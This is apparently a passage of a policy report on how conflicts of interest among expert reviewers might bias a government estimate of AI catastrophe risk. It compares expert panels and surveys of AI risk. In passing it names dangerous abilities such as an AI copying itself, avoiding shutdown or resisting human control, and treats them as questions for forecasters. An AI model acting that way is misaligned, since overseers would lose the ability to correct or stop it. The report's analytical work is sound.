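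The findings are also in dispute. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* describes a later paper that contradicts earlier research linking members' conflicts to committees' decisions. Most research covers direct payments to scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to representatives who are active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies. An economist at a think tank that depends on OpenAI's donations has the same kind of indirect tie.

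A biased vote does not necessarily bias the final decision. Daval and colleagues (2023) reported in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA favored approval more often than the advisers did. Where the FDA favored approval against its advisers' vote, removing a few members with industry ties would have done little to make the agency stricter.

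Companies can also influence the evidence before any adviser sees it. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable results on effectiveness 27 percent more often and reached favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

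A sponsor can get such results without corrupting anyone, for example by testing its drug against a competitor's drug given at too low a dose. An AI developer that pays for safety tests could similarly choose tests its model is likely to pass. If the Commerce staff relied on those tests, the draft would be flawed before it reached the reviewers. A panel without any ties could still miss the flaw, though an engineer who had worked for the developer might notice it at once.

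### Reviewers who work in the same area

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured this trade-off between knowledge and bias in peer review of grant applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). She identified applicants whose earlier work reviewers had cited, which suggested that the applicant and reviewer worked in the same area. She then compared the committees' decisions with the quality of the research that followed.

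Li found that reviewers favored applicants from their own area more than the quality of the projects justified, but were also better at telling good projects in that area from bad ones. Their knowledge did at least as much good as their bias did harm, though the margin was not large. In the published paper, she wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, while in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), she had written that they "tend to dominate". She concluded that policies meant to find impartial evaluators may lower the quality of decisions.

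Her comparison also leaves out a longer-term harm. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes her concern that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution will put less effort into their research and applications.

Li studied reviewers who were biased toward a subject, not reviewers who owned stock, so her results are little help in deciding whether the department should accept an engineer with $400,000 of developer stock. They are more relevant to specialists in AI risk, whose field would gain attention and probably funding if the government declared the risk high. Excluding all of these specialists would remove a bias, but it would also remove the people most likely to find a mistake in the scenario behind the estimate.

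Reviewers also influence one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored research proposals and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their score after seeing lower scores than to raise it after seeing higher ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in similar fields. If the Commerce reviewers behaved the same way, a panel that discussed the draft would judge it more harshly than the same six people writing separate letters.

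### Advisers who have disclosed a conflict

When the conflict rules do not exclude someone, they often rely on disclosure, which can make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they needed advice from other students who had examined it closely.

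Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when the experimenters paid them according to how accurate the estimators were, and about $20 when the experimenters paid them for high estimates instead. The average rose to about $24 when advisers paid for high estimates knew that the estimators would learn of this incentive. Estimators who learned of it trusted the advice less, but they did not discount it enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

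The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they feel a warning gives them moral permission to do so, and because they expect the listener to discount what they say. The same team found a similar effect with house prices in 2011.

Later experiments had more mixed results. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many of them to refuse, so they had nothing to declare. That supports asking for disclosure early, while a candidate can still sell her shares or turn down a consulting contract. Disclosure may also have no effect on the people who read it. In 2019 Leslie John and colleagues reported a trial at a medical journal in which reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest rated manuscripts about the same as reviewers who did not.

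A Commerce Department reviewer has less room to exaggerate than a student advising someone on the value of a jar of coins, because she must give reasons and other experts can check her arithmetic. But they can't easily check her opinion that a risk estimate of 8 percent is too high, and an official who is told she owns Google shares won't know how much to discount that opinion. The disclosure is still useful, because without it the official would not discount her opinion at all.

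Disclosure also seems to bother experts less than agencies might fear. Public Citizen's *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* cites an FDA survey in which more than three quarters of the agency's committee members would have approved of more disclosure than it then required. The survey covered only committee members, so it missed anyone who had refused to join because of the disclosure forms.

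### Estimates from companies and universities

No study appears to match each expert's AI risk estimate to their shares, grants and contracts. The closest substitutes are surveys that compare people by type of employer.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5 percent among both academics and respondents in industry. The median was 9 percent among respondents who had thought more about AI risk. Either self-selection or learning could explain this higher estimate.

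The wording of the question affected answers more than the respondent's employer did. AI Impacts gave different versions to different respondents. The median estimate was a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and a 10 percent chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would do so. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome.

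The survey paper cites an even larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave example odds of other rare events. AI experts may be less easily swayed, but a drafter who wanted a particular answer could probably get closer to that answer by rewriting the question than by choosing respondents from industry.

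Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the next round of the survey, conducted by AI Impacts in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10 percent replied, a figure Scher's spoken summary did not include. The median answer to the general extinction question had risen to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Researchers at frontier developers were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. An "industry" median that includes few people from OpenAI or Anthropic is a poor guide to how their staff would judge the Commerce draft.

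The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, has run a more selective panel since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make regular forecasts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the organizers saw no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examined AI company employees separately. The median employee expected annual US economic growth of 2.5 percent, as did the median economist, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public.

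Those comparisons concern AI progress and the economy. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of catastrophes, but *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports medians for all the experts together, not by employer. The report defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progressed slowly and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly. The median was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage by 2050.

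Financial ties could affect risk estimates even if the company and academic medians are equal. The medians could match, for example, if owning shares lowered some employees' estimates and daily contact with unreleased models raised others'. A better study, which nobody seems to have done, would ask the same people for private estimates before they joined a developer, while they worked there, and after they left and sold their shares.

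### Skeptics and worriers who tried to persuade each other

Published estimates differ more by people's views of AI than by their employers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from 99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Its survey found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so some disagreement might disappear if everyone read the same material.

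The Forecasting Research Institute tested a closely related question in April and May 2023. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

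The skeptics and the worriers estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worriers' fell from 25 to 20 percent. At the end, the worriers' median was still about 170 times the skeptics'.

Persuasion explained little of even that small movement. Six worriers lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

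Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the worriers. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worrier in 2045. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worriers gave 40 percent.

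The groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worriers started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Someone with no financial ties to an AI company could hold either view.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worrier. In their example of a useful crux, a skeptic starts at 1 percent and would move to about 3.4 percent if a certain event happened and to 0.4 percent if it did not. That skeptic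 is open to evidence, but her estimate would stay far below 20 percent either way.

Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their views only for a good reason, though conformity could also explain it. A reviewer's professional circle may therefore influence her estimate more than her grants do, and conflict forms don't cover it.

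These results come from 22 people whom the organizers chose because they disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Its staff, and members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, recommended the worried participants. A random group of AI researchers might have changed their minds more easily. But a larger tournament in 2022 produced the same pattern, even though its organizers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments.

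Scientists in other fields don't often abandon their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents reported some change of belief, 24 percent none, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. The Commerce Department should expect two weeks of discussion to improve its reviewers' arguments without bringing their probability estimates much closer together.

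### The direction of a developer's bias

A drug company wants the FDA to approve its drug. It is less obvious whether an AI developer wants a catastrophe estimate to be high or low, and people have accused developers of both. The simplest account is that developers want a low estimate because a high one could lead to costly regulation. If so, an employee with shares would have a reason to call an estimate of 8 percent too high.

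David Sacks argued the reverse in October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy to capture regulators, and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. On this view, a large developer can afford safety tests that would ruin a smaller competitor, so its staff would benefit from a high official estimate. Anthropic denied the charge and noted that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies. That exemption weakens Sacks's argument about start-ups, but a large developer could still gain from rules that cost its large rivals more.

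A third possibility is marketing. Talk of a technology powerful enough to kill everyone may impress investors and customers, even if nobody intends it as advertising. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind addressed this suspicion in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

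Some people in the series gave very high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk.

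These statements show that working for a developer does not force people to give low estimates. They don't show how common such views are, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, safety teams were overrepresented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something to say. By the time of Smartmania's report, Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded.

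People who keep their fears after giving up their financial stake provide better evidence against a purely commercial motive. Jacob Coxon repeated his warnings after he could no longer gain from Anthropic's share price. He was therefore not trying to raise the value of his stock, though he may still have other motives, such as public recognition or loyalty to people who share his fears.

Simple self-interest also does not explain AI researchers' opinions well. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Many people in the field have benefited from its rapid growth, and some could lose money or jobs in a slowdown, though academics who never had the computing power to train such models would lose much less.

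A company's interests may also differ from its employees'. An executive planning for the next ten years might welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. An engineer who plans to sell $400,000 of shares next spring mainly cares about the share price then, which a frightening government report could lower. Another engineer at the same company might want a high risk estimate because she hopes the government will force all developers to slow down together.

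Any bias from a developer tie could run in either direction, so the Commerce Department can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Including both an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee may not balance the estimate either, because both might favor a low estimate, or both a high one. Excluding such people to remove a possible distortion is reasonable when other experts are available, but the case for doing so is weaker than the case for keeping a drug company's paid adviser out of a vote on its drug.

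### From a drug vote to a probability for 2040

Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 describes how often people voted yes, not how far their beliefs moved, so it does not mean that a developer's consultant will misjudge the odds of catastrophe by the same factor. A small influence can change the vote of someone who is almost undecided, while a large one may have no effect on the vote of someone who is already sure. A reviewer of an AI risk estimate can move the number by any amount, or leave it alone and criticize the method behind it.

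A Commerce reviewer's motives may be weaker or more mixed than a drug adviser's. A favorable vote helps a drug's sponsor almost immediately, while a risk estimate affects an AI developer only if it survives a long rulemaking. But trial results limit what a drug adviser can plausibly say, and if the FDA approves the drug, patients' experience may later show she was wrong. The Commerce reviewers have no trials of AI catastrophe to consult, so a motive can influence their judgment without producing an obvious error.

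The eventual outcome would do little to expose a bad estimate. Suppose one reviewer says the chance of catastrophe by 2040 is 1 percent, another says 8 percent, and no catastrophe happens. The first reviewer gave that result a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 92 percent, so fourteen years without a catastrophe would favor the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.08. Even a reviewer who had said 40 percent could reasonably attribute the outcome to luck.

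Some related forecasts will be easier to check, such as the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by then. The department could ask reviewers for several such forecasts and compare them with events within a few years. A good record would show that a reviewer understood the near future of AI. It would be weaker evidence about their extinction forecasts, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about 2100 did not depend on the pre-2030 events they examined.

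CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. In one of its examples, you know that one side of a six-sided die has a star and that as many as four sides could have one. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six if asked whether one could. The paper recommends reporting two values, called Belief and Plausibility, instead of combining them into one probability.

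A reviewer with a stake in the die could argue for any number between one in six and four in six without making a provable mistake. In the Commerce review, financial ties and strong views have the most influence inside a gap like this. Two separate values would at least show how wide the gap is and how much of the department's 1 to 8 percent depends on whom it asked.

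## How existing AI panels have chosen their experts

If an AI risk estimate can vary widely depending on whom an agency asks, the agency's method of choosing experts matters. Governments and scientific bodies have used very different rules to choose the members of several AI panels. The President's science council consists almost entirely of technology executives and investors, while European Union law requires a panel whose members are independent of every AI provider.

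### The risk report the White House commissioned

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, and agreed at the same meeting to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on AI risk. Gold lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The third comes closest to the fear that humans could lose control of AI.

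The task force has until February 12, 2027, a total of 120 days, to finish its work. It can continue longer if necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

Some of the officials who commissioned the report had already stated their views. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the task force, told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member, called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, as reported in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. These views are not conflicts of interest, but they could affect the questions the council receives. The council would write a different report if its charge focused mainly on the danger of falling behind China than if it focused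 on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

### Who sits on the science council

The President appoints the council's members. His January 2025 order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2025), allows up to 24 members and calls for outside members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". They receive travel expenses but no pay.

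The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), published in March, names the first 13 members. The co-chairs are David Sacks and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of xAI and OpenAI, were not on the list. The table gives each member's main company tie at the time, mostly from R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake*.

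| Member | Main tie in March 2026 | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | Google trains frontier models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Meta trains its own AI models |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Owns stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle | Oracle has an OpenAI partnership worth over $300 billion |
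| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair of Oracle | Same as Ellison |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Nearly 90 percent of revenue from data centers and AI |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD | Sells AI chips in competition with Nvidia |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell Technologies | Over $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of Coinbase and Paradigm | Paradigm invests in cryptocurrency and AI |
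| David Friedberg | Chief executive of The Production Board | Invests in agriculture and biotechnology, often using AI |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive of Oklo, a reactor company | Has a deal to power Meta's data centers |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centers increase demand for electricity |
| John Martinis | Physicist at UC Santa Barbara | Co-founded Qolab, a quantum computing start-up |

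The claim that all 13 members have a financial stake in AI is true only in a loose sense. If the members reviewed the Commerce Department's draft under the 2021 National Academies policy, Brin and Zuckerberg would clearly have conflicts, because the planned rule would regulate their companies. Andreessen's firm owns part of a company the rule would regulate. Huang, Su, Dell and the two Oracle executives sell to AI developers, so a rule that slowed the training of new models could reduce their sales. The effect on Mumgaard's fusion company would be much less direct. It is hard to see how the rule would predictably affect Martinis's start-up.

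Unlike a drug company and its competitors, most of these businesses would benefit from the same result. Nvidia and AMD compete for customers, but both gain when developers build more data centers.

### Whether the council has a conflict rule

The President's order contains no conflict-of-interest clause, but federal ethics law might still apply, depending on the members' legal status. The order refers to both "distinguished individuals" and "representatives" from outside the government, and representatives generally fall outside the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. If Brin is instead a special government employee, his shares far exceed the statute's $25,000 exemption. Bloomberg estimated his wealth at $220 billion in March.

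Brin might not need an exemption, because the statute applies only to particular matters. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Government lawyers could therefore treat the report as too general to be a particular matter, which would let him help write it while keeping all his Google shares. That argument would be weaker if the council recommended specific rules for named companies.

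No waiver for work on the council appears to be public. The waivers Sacks received in March 2025 were for his earlier White House job. His disclosures still showed at least 449 AI investments, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). A bill described by Senator Warren's office (2025) would have required the Office of Government Ethics to agree before the White House issued such a waiver, and would have made his financial disclosure public.

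In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Sacks as stepping back from day-to-day AI policy. By October he was co-chair of the council writing the risk report and, according to the Journal, an outside participant in the task force that commissioned it. The President's order doesn't forbid holding both roles, but the task force is less able to judge the report's quality when one person helps both to request it and to write it.

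### Critics and defenders of the council

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said of the council's members, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." R&D World's *A science council without scientists* quotes her and reports that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration. Unlike the shareholdings, the donations connect the companies with the person the council advises.

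Huang also has a personal connection with the Commerce Department. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed access to the President, and that officials had been available every time he called. If the department wrote an AI catastrophe estimate, that relationship would be a reason, apart from his Nvidia shares, to question his independence as a reviewer.

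The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, predicted in May that the council would promote its members' businesses and produce no rigorous analysis. The group made this prediction five months before the task force asked for the risk report, so it was judging who the members are rather than anything they have written about AI risk.

The council's defenders can point to its members' technical achievements. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), and Martinis has a Nobel Prize. Members who buy, sell and finance computing at very large scale probably know more than most professors about how quickly developers can expand it. That knowledge is useful for forecasting AI progress but less useful for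 judging whether a model would resist human control, which requires people who test models.

Earlier councils also included people from industry, but in a smaller proportion. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted eight university scientists and only two chief executives among the 15 people who served during Trump's first term. The other five were technology or research chiefs from industry. President Biden's council included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who has spent his career in AI research. In March the White House promised more appointments, and it could move closer to the old pattern by filling the remaining seats with scientists.

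The members' public positions are also one-sided. Andreessen gave $12.5 million to a political committee that supports AI companies, and Huang urged lawmakers in December 2025 to oppose a bill allowing states to regulate AI. Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear. None of the 13 is known mainly for warning about an AI catastrophe. A panel reviewing the Commerce draft would need someone who could argue that 8 percent is too low, and that person would be hard to find among the council's first members.

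### Outside review of the council's report

According to the White House account, the task force will consult AI developers, other industry groups, consumer and civil liberties advocates, and law enforcement agencies. The account mentions no outside peer review of the council's report. Consultation lets these groups try to influence the work, but it doesn't require anyone to check the analysis or require the council to answer criticism in public.

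The Bulletin probably does not require a review either, as long as the report is only advice to the President and no agency adopts it. If the Commerce Department used a probability from the report to support a rule, it would have to arrange a review, and the council members who had worked on the report could not be reviewers.

The council could improve the report without changing its own membership. The President's order lets it create technical advisory groups and directs it to seek information from universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. A group of six people who test models could write the chapter on model control, and the council could publish the chapter with their names and financial ties. The council's members would still decide what the final report said.

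The next Congress may also ask questions. Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena powers from January 3, 2027, 40 days before the task force's deadline. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive in November. Such an investigation could reveal a council member's dealings with the government, but probably after he had given his advice.

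### The National Academies' AI studies

The National Academies choose their own committee members and apply the 2021 policy to them. Three of their recent AI publications are close enough to the subject to serve as models: a 2025 report on the future of work, a 2025 report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology, and a 2026 "rapid expert consultation" on cybersecurity. Kearney (2026) describes all three in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*.

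The Academies disclose unavoidable conflicts separately for each committee. Kearney's overview does not include those disclosures, so it does not show how often the Academies needed the exception for AI experts. An official planning the Commerce review should ask the Academies for all three sets of disclosures and the names of the people who declined to serve. The refusals would show whether the Academies had trouble finding experts without conflicts or preferred someone from industry.

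The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, both professors, chaired the committee on the future of work, and its members included Horvitz, a Microsoft employee. Microsoft sells tools that automate office work, so it has an interest in how Congress responds to job losses. But a general study of the labor market would affect Microsoft's revenue only indirectly, so the Academies could conclude that Horvitz had no conflict.

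The subjects of the three studies also explain why the Academies could draw on so many kinds of people. Labor economists, biologists and network security specialists can write most of a report on AI in their own fields without having worked at an AI company. Fewer professions outside AI have expertise that would help estimate the chance that AI escapes human control.

### The European Union's scientific panel

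The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel can warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, when it suspects that a model poses an EU-wide risk. It also advises on which models need the strictest supervision and helps develop methods for testing them.

The Commission selects the members. Article 68 of the act requires each of them to have expertise in AI, to be able to work objectively, and to be independent of "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must declare their interests in declarations that are made public. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, with renewable terms of two years.

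The independence requirement is stricter than the National Academies policy in two ways. It has no exception for unavoidable conflicts, so the Commission cannot appoint an OpenAI engineer even if nobody else has the same expertise. It also covers all providers, not only those the panel's advice might affect, so a researcher at a company that makes AI software for sorting job applications does not count as independent, even if she would advise only on frontier models.

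Read literally, the requirement could exclude people whom nobody would suspect of bias. The act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, even for free. A university that built a chatbot for its students might qualify, and its professors would then be employees of a provider. The Commission presumably doesn't apply the requirement this literally, since doing so would exclude much of Europe's computer science faculty.

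Article 68 does not specify when shares or grants make an expert insufficiently independent. It sets no value below which shares don't count, and it has no exemption for merit-based research money. A professor with $500 of Google stock could serve under the Academies policy but might have to sell the stock to join the EU panel, and it is unclear whether she could keep a Google research grant. The experts' public declarations will therefore show the standard applied in practice more clearly than the act does.

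The act makes up for some of the knowledge that its independence rule excludes. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents that only a developer has, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commerce Department has no comparable power over developers and depends on the voluntary testing agreements they have signed with CAISI. An American panel with the same independence rule but without these powers would know less than the European panel.

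### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

The panel's rules are mainly about representation. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. The limit on affiliations would still allow Google, Microsoft and Alibaba to have two employees each on the panel.

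More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning and one of the best-known people warning about AI, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. The American delegation objected to the panel as an overreach of the UN's authority, not because of its members' finances.

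The vote gives the panel political legitimacy, but it is a poor way to check for conflicts. Delegates voted on all 40 names together, so a government that doubted one member's independence had to accept that member or reject everyone. The Bulletin's approach is more practical for this purpose, because an official checks each reviewer separately and can replace one without restarting the selection.

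### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risks. The report began with an international summit in Britain in 2023, and the British government asked him to lead it. He assembled the writers. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated an advisory panel, which commented on the drafts. The first full edition, published in January 2025, involved 96 experts.

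Reviewers of the first edition included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as members of nonprofits. The writers had full discretion over the content, so they could use the companies' corrections without having to act on their complaints.

The Commerce case reverses these roles, though. Government staff would write the draft and outsiders would review it, so a developer's employee who served as a reviewer would hold the position the Bulletin is meant to protect. The closest equivalent to the report's industry reviewers would be companies that submit public comments, which the department's reviewers could read and then reject.

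The report dealt with experts' opinions by including people who disagreed with each other. Its senior advisers in 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has repeatedly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of such warnings. Bengio's own views are well known, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, whose early donors included Coefficient Giving. Under the 2021 Academies policy, he would probably have to disclose his public statements and his position at LawZero, but neither would ordinarily disqualify him.

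Someone who distrusted Bengio could still object that the chair chooses the writers. Narayanan's presence helps answer that objection, but an adviser has less influence than the person who edits the final text. The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, which both men could accept. If it had needed to choose between 1 and 8 percent, the division of authority among the chair, the writers and the advisers would have mattered much more.

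### How the panels treat different ties

The table compares what the five arrangements allow. For the Academies, it covers only cases where the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the company concerned.

| Panel | Current employees of AI companies | Shareholders | Holders of research grants | People with public positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's science council | Allowed, including chief executives | Allowed by the order, though ethics law may apply | No rule in the order | Allowed, with "diverse perspectives" |
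| National Academies committees | Only if the conflict is unavoidable | Same as employees, from $15,000 | Allowed if the grant is merit-based and unrestricted | Allowed if open-minded, with recent authored statements disclosed |
| EU scientific panel | Barred if the company is a provider | Must be independent, with no minimum set for shares | Must be independent, with no specific rule on grants | Allowed if objective |
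| UN scientific panel | Allowed, with at most two from one employer | Allowed, with conflicts disclosed | Allowed, with conflicts disclosed | Allowed |
| International AI Safety Report | Comment as reviewers, while writers decide | No published limit | No published limit | Allowed, with opposing views among the advisers |

All five allow people with public positions to serve. Their rules differ most on employment, which is also the easiest tie to verify. Research grants get the least attention. Only the Academies have a detailed rule about them, even though most academics who study AI risk depend far more on grants than on shares.

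The council's rule is the least suitable for the Commerce review. Even if the President admired Zuckerberg, the Bulletin's process would require the department to examine his ties to the companies it planned to regulate before putting him on a panel. Under the Academies policy, the department would also have to show that his conflict was unavoidable.

### Whether enough unconflicted experts exist

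The EU's panel is the best test of whether a strict rule leaves enough eligible experts, because it is the only one of the five that requires independence from AI providers without exception. The Commission asked for 60 members, ten times as many as a panel of six. That is encouraging, but the 60 places cover all work on general-purpose models. An expert in measuring bias in language models, for example, could be an excellent member of the EU panel but lack useful knowledge about human extinction.

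The other large panels are weaker evidence. The UN had about 65 applicants for each place, so many people want to serve, but that figure doesn't show how many were qualified or how many owned AI shares. The International AI Safety Report brought together nearly 100 experts, many of them academics, but did not screen them by the Academies' financial rules. I think these numbers make it hard to argue that a department needs current developers' employees to fill six seats, though six people chosen without them might not have every kind of expertise the charge called for.

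Some experts have also served on more than one panel. Bengio chairs one international panel and sits on another, and Horvitz served on both President Biden's science council and an Academies committee. If the Commerce Department approached the most obvious candidates, they might already be busy, or these supposedly independent reviewers might repeat the judgment of a report that the department's own staff had cited.

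The main thing independent panels lack is recent knowledge from inside the companies. A professor can read a developer's published safety tests but usually doesn't know which tests the company ran but didn't publish, how an unreleased model behaved during training, or how closely engineers followed the company's safety rules. The EU tries to get this knowledge through legal demands, and the International AI Safety Report tries to get it by inviting companies to comment. Both methods depend on outsiders knowing what to ask for, and former employees often know this.

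Existing AI panels may also lack people who understand probability judgments. The EU act calls for expertise in AI, and the President's order calls for expertise in science, technology, education and innovation. Neither mentions experience in eliciting probabilities from experts or in estimating the risk of events that have never happened. An elicitation specialist could find an error in the Commerce draft that all 60 members of the EU panel might miss.

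## Putting together a review panel

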